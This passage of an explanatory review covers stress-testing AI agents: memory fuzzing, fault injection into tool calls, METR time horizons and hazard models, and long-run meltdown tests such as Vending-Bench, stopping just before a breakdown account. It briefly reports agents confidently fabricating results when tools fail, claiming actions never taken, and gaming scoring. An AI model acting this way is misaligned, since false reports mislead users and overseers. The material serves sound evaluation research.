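The fuzzer U-Fuzz starts from a saved copy of an agent's memory and a question about it. It then changes either the question or the memory, but not both, in a way that has a known correct effect. Rephrasing the question should leave the answer the same. If a user who played tennis every week now plays every other week, the answer should change to match. If the tester deletes a fact, the agent should stop using it. U-Fuzz records a failure when the two runs are not related in the expected way.

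As in coverage-guided fuzzing, U-Fuzz keeps the mutants that retrieve new records or retrieve familiar ones in a new order. It does not use the failure verdicts to guide the search, so it does not favour cases that merely trip up the grading rule. On one benchmark of long conversations, Meng and colleagues gave each method 8,000 runs on each of four memory systems:

| Method | Distinct failures found, lowest to highest across the four systems |
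|---|---|
| Random mutation | 13–22 |
| Guided only by reaching new records | 28–31 |
| U-Fuzz | 45–73 |

Reaching every record is a less useful goal for testing memory than reaching every branch is for testing code. On one system, the method guided only by new records retrieved 47% of the records and U-Fuzz retrieved 46%, but U-Fuzz found twice as many failures. Whether an agent uses a record correctly depends on the question and on what else is stored, so a tester has to test the same record many times.

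Dividing these counts by 8,000 would not give a failure rate, because each distinct failure counts once, no matter how often it occurs. A mistake that would affect one in ten users adds as much to the total as one that would affect one in a million.

### Finding failures and estimating rates

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues compared debug testing, which looks for faults, with operational testing, which samples real use. They judged each method by how reliable the program was after programmers had fixed whatever the tests found. A hypothetical example shows why neither method is always better by that standard.

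Suppose an agent has one common fault that makes 1% of tasks fail and 20 rare faults that each make one task in 100,000 fail. Its failure rate is 1.02%. A debug tester aims 100 runs at unusual cases and finds 15 of the rare faults but misses the common one. Fixing all 15 reduces the failure rate only to 1.005%. An operational tester who runs 100 tasks drawn from real use has a 63% chance of finding the common fault, and fixing it reduces the rate to 0.02%.

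If developers have already removed the common fault, the advantage shifts to debug testing. Running 100 ordinary tasks has only a 2% chance of revealing a fault, while the debug tester can cut the remaining failure rate by three quarters. Developers then have good reason to turn to fuzzing. But only the operational test estimates how often the agent fails, and 100 tasks without a failure are weak evidence about rare faults.

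Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, measured the conflict between the two aims on real agents. Running an agent through a whole benchmark is expensive, so they asked which tasks a tester should choose on a limited budget. They compared 14 methods for choosing tasks on ten benchmarks, using published results for 12 to 101 agents per benchmark. The methods could use task descriptions but not any agent's results.

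One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 tasks in which an agent has to resolve a reported problem in a piece of software. With a budget of 100 tasks, the median results across 13 agents were:

| How the tester chose 100 tasks | Failures found | Error in estimated success rate, percentage points | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.4 | 3.3 | $45 |
| Spread across kinds of task | 29.0 | 1.8 | $47 |
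| Hardest first, as rated by a judge model | 53.0 | 25.8 | $80 |

Choosing the tasks that a judge model rated hardest exposed nearly twice as many failures as choosing at random, but it gave a success rate that was far too low. For example, the agent GPT 5.2 Codex failed 53% of the tasks rated hardest, compared with 27.2% of the full set (136 of 500).

Across the ten benchmarks, all six difficulty-based methods were significantly better than random choice at finding failures and significantly worse at estimating the success rate. Choosing tasks of many different kinds gave the best estimate on five benchmarks, but on a set of competitive programming problems its error was 13.8 points, against 4.2 for random choice. A random sample is unbiased whatever the benchmark contains.

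Hard tasks also cost more to run, which reduces their advantage for finding failures. In the SWE-bench Verified figures, the hardest tasks revealed only about 9% more failures per dollar than random ones. They would still save time for a developer who reads the runs by hand, since more than half of the runs on them contain a failure.

Reweighting cannot correct the estimate from the hardest 100 tasks, because the other 400 had no chance of being chosen. But a tester can find more failures and still get an unbiased estimate by using importance sampling, as long as every task has a known chance of being chosen. With GPT 5.2 Codex, the tester could draw 50 tasks at random from the hardest 100 and 50 from the rest. This would find about 37 failures on average, ten more than a random sample of 100 tasks. If the tester then weighted the hard group by one fifth and the rest by four fifths, to match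 their shares of the benchmark, the estimate would be unbiased and only slightly less precise than one from a random sample.

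## Tool faults injected at rising rates

Fault injection means making components fail on purpose. It is the agent test closest to loading a wing until it breaks, because the tester can make an agent's tools fail at any chosen rate, whereas fuzzing has no load to raise. The tester puts a layer of software between the agent and its tools. For some tool calls, this layer delays the result, alters it or returns an error instead. The load is the share of calls disrupted in this way.

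Engineers injected faults into processors and memory long before agents existed. As *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains, many faults are too rare or dangerous to wait for in a live system. Netflix built Chaos Monkey, which *MA-Mesh* (2026) describes as randomly shutting down parts of a running service to see whether the rest keeps working. This practice became known as chaos engineering, and *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) lists Amazon and Microsoft among the companies that adopted it.

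For agents, testers mostly imitate the common faults of online services. A tool may time out or reject a request because it has received too many (a rate limit). It may return only part of the data, or return all of it in a changed format, for example with a field renamed.

### Retries and lasting faults

The fault rate usually applies to each tool call, so an agent encounters more faults on longer tasks. At a rate of 20%, the chance of at least one fault is 36% for a task with two calls and 89% for a task with ten. The outcome then depends on whether the agent retries and whether a retry can succeed.

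Suppose a task needs five successful calls and each attempt fails independently of the others. The share of tasks that an agent completes would then be:

| Fault rate | One attempt per call | Up to three attempts | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 33% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 30% | 17% | 87% | 99% |
| 50% | 3% | 51% | 85% |
| 70% | 0.2% | 12% | 40% |

Without retries, the agent's success rate declines from the start and falls to 50% at a fault rate of about 13%. With three attempts per call, it barely changes at first, then drops steeply, reaching 50% at a fault rate of about 51%, so a test that stops at 20% would miss the drop. If the faults are permanent, as when a provider suspends an account, retries don't help and the first column applies to all three agents.

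### A surface with few points on it

*ReliabilityBench* expresses an agent's reliability as R(k, ε, λ), the probability that k separate runs of a task all succeed (pass^k) when the tester rewords the task to degree ε and injects faults at level λ. An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs scores 81% at k = 2. At ε = 0.1 the tester substitutes synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the requirements. At ε = 0.2 the tester also paraphrases the task, adds irrelevant details and has the user correct a mistake halfway through. At λ = 0.2 the tester injects faults into about 17.5% of tool calls.

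The failure criterion depends only on the final state of the simulated system. If the task was to book a flight for Bob, a program checks that the right flight has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name. The agent can reach that state in any way, and it gets no credit for claiming a booking it never made.

The experiment tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Both models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Gemini's success rate was 96.9% with the original wording and 88.1% with rewording at ε = 0.2, or 14 more failures in 160 runs. Each figure pools runs with and without tool faults, so the difference is due to rewording.

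*ReliabilityBench* also compared two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and calling tools, while Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reviews its own failures. The paper concludes that the simpler ReAct is more robust, but the differences could be due to chance. At ε = 0.2 with Gemini, ReAct succeeded in 72 of 80 runs and Reflexion in 69. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Chance could also explain the difference between fault types, where agents completed 75 of 80 runs when every fault was a rate limit and 79 of 80 when every fault was a timeout.

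The paper defines a "critical threshold", the point at which reliability drops below an acceptable level, but the experiment didn't test for it. The paper also defines a heavier fault level, λ = 0.3, but the experiment used only λ = 0 and λ = 0.2. With a mixture of faults at λ = 0.2, agents still completed 77 of 80 runs.

### A ratio capped at one

Rabanser and colleagues tested newer models, released up to mid-2026, and summarised each one's tolerance of faults in a single number:

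fault robustness = the smaller of 1 and (accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults)

The tests covered 15 models on two benchmarks, τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and GAIA, which asks questions that require web browsing and work with files. Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA for robustness to technical failures. Rewording the instructions separated the models much more clearly, especially on GAIA, where several did considerably worse. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that models handle real technical failures but have trouble with reworded instructions.

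The difference in size between the two loads may explain much of this. The stated fault rate was 20%, but in the published pseudocode the injector retries each failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. These retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time. By that calculation, only 2.1% of calls reach the agent as failures, and a task with ten calls has a 19% chance of including one. Nine-tenths of the faults were explicit errors such as timeouts, and few involved missing or malformed data. The rewording test, by contrast, changed the instructions for every task.

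A ratio measured at one fault rate also doesn't show an agent's breaking point. In the table above, the agents with three and five attempts per call would score 0.96 and 0.998 at a fault rate of 20%, and a test of ordinary size could easily miss the difference. At 70%, the agent with five attempts completes more than three times as many tasks as the agent with three.

Capping the ratio at 1 also hides random variation. If an agent happens to succeed in 80% of runs without faults and 84% with them, the ratio is 1.05 but the published score is 1, so readers can't see that chance can move the ratio by several points. An agent that succeeds in 40% of runs with or without faults also scores 1, and so ranks above an agent that falls from 95% to 90%. Publishing the success rate at several fault levels would avoid all of these problems.

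### Errors that look like answers

The kind of fault can matter more than how often it occurs. Iannillo (2025), in *ChaosLLM*, gave three OpenAI models, all now old, five simple tasks such as splitting a restaurant bill. Each fault lasted for the whole run, and each type of fault affected 45 runs:

| Fault | Correct answers | Most common other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reply | 45 | None |
| Obviously garbled result | 37 | Wrong answer (7) |
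| Tool unreachable | 31 | Wrong answer (9) |
| Slightly wrong result | 20 | Wrong answer (24) |
| No reply at all | 15 | Ran out of time (28) |

A correct answer did not always mean that the agent had recovered from a fault. In every run where a tool was set to hang and the agent still answered correctly, the agent had worked out the answer itself without calling that tool. The fault never occurred in those runs, so they are not evidence that the agent can tolerate it.

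More recent experiments confirm that plausible errors are harder to catch than explicit ones. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. Even the lower figure overstates how well agents detected errors, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong.

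*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) ran agents on 30 tasks with nine types of fault and found that the type of fault affected how agents failed more than the choice of model did. Depending on the model, between 6% and 26% of runs with faults ended in a confident fabrication. When the tool returned only part of the data, the rate reached 38%. When the tool refused outright, agents that failed tended to admit it. A tester could make the same agent look sturdy by injecting timeouts or fragile by injecting incomplete data, and a single fragility curve for all tool faults would hide this difference.

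Quiet faults also complicate the failure criterion. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that after the tester injects a wrong value, a later tool call may show the agent the correct one in time, too late or not at all. An agent that refunds the wrong amount after seeing two conflicting prices has missed a warning, but even a perfect agent might do the same if it saw only the false price. Because the fault and the outcome are the same in both runs, the tester also has to record what the agent could have known.

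### Few tests reach the breaking point

*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on filling gaps in a course timetable while the software rejected 0%, 10% or 30% of its tool calls. Performance fell noticeably at 10% and further at 30%, with the largest drops on tasks with more gaps and more misleading options.

A rate of 10% was severe here because the tasks were long. The model averaged 156 steps per task across the benchmark, so if most steps included a tool call, around 15 calls would have been rejected in a typical run. *ReliabilityBench*'s tasks needed only about two to five calls on average. Yang and colleagues tested only one model under faults, on one kind of task, and published the results as coloured grids. The results show that performance declined, but not whether it would have collapsed at 40%.

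Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, went up to 50% in steps of ten points. They compared several ways of handling faults on 100 tasks:

| Response to a fault | Average success, 0–30% faults | Average success, 40–50% faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 49.3% |
| Retry | 98.4% | 86.7% |
| Diagnose the fault and choose a remedy | 99.6% | 97.3% |

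Only the design with no recovery came close to breaking. As in the idealised table, retries kept success high at mild fault rates and delayed the decline. But the main experiment simulated the agent instead of running a live model, so its curves show the effect of the recovery rules. A real model might misread an error or give up early. Suresh Babu and Agrawal did test a live model, but in a much smaller experiment.

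Software for a full test to failure already exists. *Chaos Testing*, documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, describes a "degradation sweep" that corrupts a tool's output at eight levels, from 0% to 100%. The developer looks for the level at which success falls below one half and checks whether the decline is gradual or sudden. The documentation gives no results, and its example runs one task once at each level, which is too few runs to locate a threshold.

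None of these experiments with live models has a published curve that runs all the way from normal operation to failure. The available results suggest that agents that cannot recover decline gradually, while agents that retry decline later and more steeply, but three fault levels are too few to confirm either pattern.

### Injected faults and real ones

In most of these experiments the testers chose the fault rates themselves. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) instead based its mixture of faults on real reports. The researchers used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public collections of tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. In the resulting mixture, 91.3% of faults were permanent, meaning they recurred on every call until someone fixed them, and only 0.75%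 were brief and cleared up by themselves.

People rarely report a glitch that disappears, so this mixture probably contains too many permanent faults. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this and call the mixture a stress profile. It reflects how common each kind of fault is among reports, not how often tools fail in operation. In the experiment, about 88% of runs under this profile encountered at least one fault.

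The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but 88% to 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and framework. Counting every finished run as a success would have missed most of this decline. The 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its normal score than the 20-billion-parameter model, although the experiment could not rule out a modest difference.

Half of the faults in *ReliabilityBench*'s mixture were timeouts and temporary rate limits, which a retry can overcome. This is probably one reason its agents coped so much better, though the models and tasks also differed.

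In the MCP experiment, agents could also partly determine their own load. One framework met 8.6 faults per run on average and another only 1.8, because they called tools different numbers of times. An agent that keeps calling a broken tool meets more faults, while one that answers from memory may meet none. In one run, an agent did a series of unit conversions without its tools and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Excluding runs without faults increases the average drop in score from 60% to 67%.

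To turn such results into a failure rate in use, a tester needs to know how often real tools fail and how long each fault lasts. If 1% of attempts fail independently, the idealised agent that tries each of five calls up to three times fails about five tasks in a million. A test at a fault rate of 20% would give a failure rate of 3.9%, nearly 8,000 times too high. But if one in a hundred real faults is permanent, the agent fails about one task in 2,000, a hundred times as many as with independent faults alone.

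A company can estimate some of these figures from its own logs by counting failed calls and checking how soon the same tool worked again. Other companies' figures may not apply because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, agents can encounter tools and web pages that their designers never listed. Logs record timeouts, but a plausible wrong value looks like a normal result, so a company has to check samples of its tools' output against a trusted source to learn how common such errors are.

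## Longer tasks and the chance of failure

Agents fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, even when all their tools work, so testers can use task length as a load. A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, so the agent would fail more often even if its error rate per step stayed constant. The agent might also get worse as it works, as an aluminium part does when repeated flights lengthen a crack.

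The two explanations imply different hazards, where the hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. An agent with a constant hazard is as likely to fail in the tenth hour of a task, if it gets that far, as in the first, so starting afresh halfway through would make no difference. If the hazard rises during the task, the agent shows something like fatigue, and a fresh start would help.

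### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. This time horizon is a failure threshold, with task length as the equivalent of the load in a destructive test.

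To find it, METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The agent then attempts each task about six times. Each attempt passes or fails, and reviewers look for runs that gamed the scoring. In a technical note, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

S(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply that probability falls as t increases. The formula does not include the agent's running time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel.

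The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

The exact horizon is less certain than the trend. People differ a lot in how long they take to finish a task, and METR estimates in a note that only 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

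A few unexpected failures on very short tasks can also raise the estimated horizon. The fitted curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so the failures flatten the whole curve. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for the models hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

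METR's tasks are also neater than most jobs, with clear instructions and success criteria, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November tests included some that required more judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

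Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a general index of model capability, not from METR's own measurements. Impossible tasks could also explain part of the difference. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would make its 80% horizon very short. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to apply a benchmark threshold directly to a company's own work.

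### A constant hazard

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for METR's early results. Suppose an agent has the same chance, q, of getting through each minute of human work without a fatal mistake. Its chance of getting through t minutes is q multiplied by itself t times, or q^t. If h is the length at which this chance equals one half, then:

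S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord calls h the agent's half-life. The formula also gives the longest task that an agent can do at any required success rate p:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes has about a 1.1% chance of failing in each minute. It succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of up to 19 minutes and at least 90% of the time on tasks of up to 9 minutes. The limit is 52 seconds for 99% success and 5 seconds for 99.9%. Each further "nine" of reliability divides the maximum task length by about ten.

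Ord suggests that a long task is a chain of subtasks and that an agent fails the whole task if it fails any of them. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If this is right, agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He did not formally compare the half-life model with METR's curve using statistics.

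The constant-hazard model fit people less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so the model predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was above 20%. Ord noted that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. However, the data also pooled people of different ability, which can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. In a footnote, he warned that pooling tasks of different difficulty could have the same effect on the agents' curves.

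### Why the hazard seemed to fall

In early 2026, more flexible fits suggested that the hazard falls as a task goes on. They used the Weibull curve, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of parts:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and this is Ord's half-life model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) reports that Fergus Hamilton obtained a κ of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art models. Ord then revised his view and wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

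The shape of the curve makes a large difference to the failure rate on short tasks. The table shows what three values of κ would imply for an agent with a 27-hour horizon:

| Human time for the task | Failure rate, κ = 1 | Failure rate, κ = 0.9 | Failure rate, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.6% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| 2 hours | 5% | 6% | 14% |
| 8 hours | 19% | 21% | 28% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
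| 100 hours | 92% | 89% | 78% |

The failure rate on 15-minute tasks could differ by a factor of six between agents with the same horizon. A company whose staff mostly give the agent tasks of that length would learn more from this failure rate than from the horizon. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

When METR predicted results on groups of tasks left out of each fit, the Weibull curve did about as well as most versions of the logistic curve, so the data do not clearly show which curve is better.

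Even a perfect Weibull fit with κ below 1 would not show that the hazard falls during any single task. An engineer who draws an S-N curve repeats the load on specimens of the same kind, but METR's short and long tasks are different tasks, and some are harder per minute than others. Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of 4 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes:

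| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent chance of failing in the last 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 30 minutes | 92% | 25% | 58% | 20% |
| 45 minutes | 88% | 13% | 50% | 14% |
| 60 minutes | 84% | 6% | 45% | 10% |

The apparent hazard falls from 27% to 10%, even though each task's hazard is constant. At longer lengths, the agent's successes increasingly come from easy tasks, which have a low hazard.

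Zhao proves that this can happen with any Weibull curve whose κ is 1 or less, and with any METR curve whose β is 1 or less. β is 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, so readers can check METR's curve from those two numbers. Where β is below 1, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Testing more tasks would make the curve more precise but would not show which.

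### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs provide some of the missing information because they show how much success rates differ among tasks of the same length. If every 30-minute task in the invented example had the average success rate of 58%, two runs of the same task would both succeed 34% of the time. Because the tasks differ, both runs succeed 84% of the time on the easy tasks and 6% of the time on the hard ones, for an average of 45%. This probability of two successes is called pass^2.

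A single run of a 60-minute task also has a 45% success rate, because under a constant hazard two 30-minute runs carry the same total risk as one 60-minute run of the same difficulty. If the hazard rose during a run, the 60-minute run would be riskier than the two shorter ones, so pass^2 at 30 minutes would equal the single-run success rate on a task shorter than an hour.

Zhao turns this into a measurement. If the total hazard in a task grows as t^k, then:

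pass^2 at length t = single-run success at length 2^(1/k) × t

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. For a 30-minute task, the matching length is 60 minutes if k is 1, about 42 minutes if k is 2, and 120 minutes if k is 0.5. A tester can calculate k by drawing both curves and measuring the horizontal distance between them.

Tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty for real agents. METR reports that an agent using GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It never solved another third, and its results on the rest varied from run to run. If it solved the rest half the time, its overall success rate would be 50% and its pass^2 about 42%, far above the 25% expected if every task had the same 50% chance of success.

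Treating k as a property of the agent also requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps alone. Suppose an agent completes 90% of 24-step tasks and 60% of 48-step tasks. It may complete the first half of the long task 90% of the time and then do worse in the second half. Or the extra length may make the task harder from the start, so that the agent has a 77% chance of completing each half.

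Zhao proves that whenever final results are consistent with the prefix assumption, no analysis of them can show that the assumption is false. To check the assumption, the tester has to record whether each run is still correct at a fixed point, such as step 24.

### The same steps in a longer task

To test the assumption, Zhao used a chain of simple calculations. The prompt contains a starting number and two lists. At each step, the model multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. The 48-step version begins with the same 24 steps as the short version, so any difference in accuracy on those steps comes from the rest of the prompt or the longer task.

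Zhao ran four experiments, each with 100 new chains and eight runs of each chain in each version, and registered the main checks in advance. In the first, the model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. This was a fall of 15.5 percentage points overall, though 17 of the 100 chains had better results in the longer version.

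Accuracy on the shared steps also fell in the other experiments. In the second, it fell by 14.0 points with the same sampling settings and by 12.8 points with the settings the model's developers recommend. In the third, it fell by 9.5 points. The fourth used another model, gpt-oss-20b, which made so few mistakes on short chains that Zhao compared chains of 48 and 96 steps. Accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 points.

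In the second experiment, extra length raised the failure rate late in the steps that the shorter and longer tasks shared. With the recommended settings, it had almost no effect on the first six steps. But among runs that were correct through step 18, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

A longer task also has longer lists in its prompt. To separate the two, Zhao gave the models long lists but asked them to output only the first half of the values. This required an extra sentence in the prompt, so the experiments also measured its effect:

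| Change to the prompt | Fall in accuracy, Qwen3-8B (percentage points) | Fall in accuracy, gpt-oss-20b (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Added sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Longer lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Request for more steps | 1.3 | 11.4 |

Longer lists account for the largest share on both models. For Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens (words or parts of words), far fewer than studies of long inputs usually involve. But the model also wrote 1.42 times as much in response, so the experiment cannot separate the difficulty of finding an entry in a longer list from the effect of producing more text.

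The effect of asking for more steps is less clear, because that change also removed the extra sentence. The effect was small for Qwen3-8B and could be due to chance, but it was clearly harmful for gpt-oss-20b. Some of gpt-oss-20b's failures were 69 runs of the 96-step task that gave no readable answer. Even if all 69 had been correct on the shared steps, the total fall would have been at least 22.8 points.

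These experiments also measured the hazard within a single task, without the prefix assumption. If the hazard were constant, a run's chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of its chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the success rate was 49.5 percentage points below the rate this rule gives. For gpt-oss-20b on the 96-step task, it was 13.2 points below. So for at least some chains, the risk was greater in the second half than in the first.

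This is the clearest evidence here of something like fatigue, but it comes from two fairly small models doing arithmetic in a single reply. An agent that uses tools, by contrast, receives new information at each step and can check its work. Zhao does not claim that METR's longer tasks have harder openings, and that would need to be tested separately.

### METR's repeated runs

Zhao also applied the pass^2 method to two sets of published METR results, with 170 and 228 tasks. None of the analyses that Zhao counts as evidence showed the hazard clearly decreasing over the course of a task. For the strongest models, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, most analyses pointed to an increasing hazard. In the main analysis, the 95% interval for k was entirely above 1 for all five of these models in the older set and nine of the ten in the newer set.

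Other researchers had reached compatible results from the same data. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría, who found that the 50% horizon for four successes in four runs was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one run. A constant hazard would make it 4 times shorter, and the observed ratio implies a k of about 1.6. An anonymous paper under review, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, also found values of k above 1 after allowing for differences between tasks.

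The finding depends heavily on the choice of tasks. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, k was no longer clearly above 1 for any of the ten models in the newer set. Runs started together might also fail together, for example because of a server fault. Repeated runs would then agree more often, which would make a constant hazard look like a rising one. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the result held for all five models in the older set but for only three of the five models that could be tested in the newer set.

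The prefix assumption is a bigger problem. If the opening steps are harder in longer tasks, success falls faster with length and the estimate of k is too high. This seems to have happened in the arithmetic experiments, where in one case k was estimated at 7.45 from final results and 4.20 from progress within the runs. METR's results could therefore come from agents that get worse as they work, or from longer tasks that are harder throughout.

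METR or another tester could separate these explanations by building tasks that start with the same steps but differ in length, and recording whether each run was still correct at the end of the shared steps. METR already repeats its runs, so the extra work would be designing the tasks.

### How far the comparison with fatigue holds

A model's own mistakes are one possible cause of a rising error rate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2026 paper that Zhao cites, Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers. At each turn, the model looked up some words and added their numbers to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, yet accuracy per step fell as the conversation went on.

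Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Models made more mistakes when their history contained more mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. This happened in larger models too, but models that reasoned before answering were much less affected.

Self-conditioning cannot directly explain the rise in Zhao's experiments. Zhao's models reasoned before answering, and a run counted as failed from its first wrong step, so later mistakes did not affect the result. Self-conditioning matters more for agents whose tasks allow them to recover from mistakes. For these agents, one uncorrected mistake may make another more likely, and the chance of failure then depends on how quickly the agent or a person corrects the first one.

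Agents sometimes describe themselves as tired, but this is weak evidence of fatigue. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow test for eight older models. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward or wait for a larger one. Among agents that took the small reward, 10.6% mentioned tiredness, boredom or accumulated effort in their reasoning just before doing so, and the share rose to 19.7% in the last six steps.

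Bogdanov and colleagues treat these statements as self-reported justifications, not as causes. The stated reasons also changed with the character the agent was told to play. Agents playing children mostly cited impulse or craving, while those playing older people mostly weighed pros and cons.

A run changes only a model's context, which is the instructions, earlier results and previous reasoning it receives as input. A new run can start with a short context, whereas resting a metal part does not repair a fatigue crack.

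Zhao tried this by giving Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asking for steps 25 to 48 as a separate task. Failure rates returned to those of a short task, between 1.4% and 4.6% for each block of six steps. So at least about 83% of the separate runs got all 24 steps right, whereas fewer than 40% of the unbroken runs got all 48 right. The improvement could come from the shorter lists, removing the model's earlier reasoning, or both. It also depended on starting from a correct value. An agent that restarts from its own unchecked result could carry an earlier mistake into the new run.

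## Agents run until they collapse

When a metal part breaks, engineers examine the broken surface to find where the crack began and how it spread. An agent's success rate doesn't show how its failures began or developed. If two agents each fail one task in five, one may stop and report a problem while the other sends dozens of emails about an emergency that doesn't exist. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an agent as coherent if its actions stay consistent with one goal and one developing plan. Researchers call a severe loss of coherence a meltdown. To observe one, a tester lets an agent run for a long time and reads the record of what it did.

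### A vending machine business

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It looks for wholesalers online, orders stock by email and sets prices. It also directs a sub-agent, which stands in for the person who would fill the machine and collect the cash. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines each day's sales from the prices, the season and the weather.

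None of these jobs is hard, and they don't get harder as the run goes on. The test is therefore closer to a fatigue test than to bending a wing, because it repeats a modest load many times. Backlund and Petersson ran most models five times, for up to 2,000 messages per run. A run ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's final net worth, including unsold stock:

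| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |

These models are now old, but the variation between their runs is still informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the human on average but sold nothing in its worst run. The message limit also stopped some agents that were still selling, so the averages understate how long the best runs could have lasted.

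### One breakdown, step by step

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run covered about 18 simulated days and 1,076 messages:

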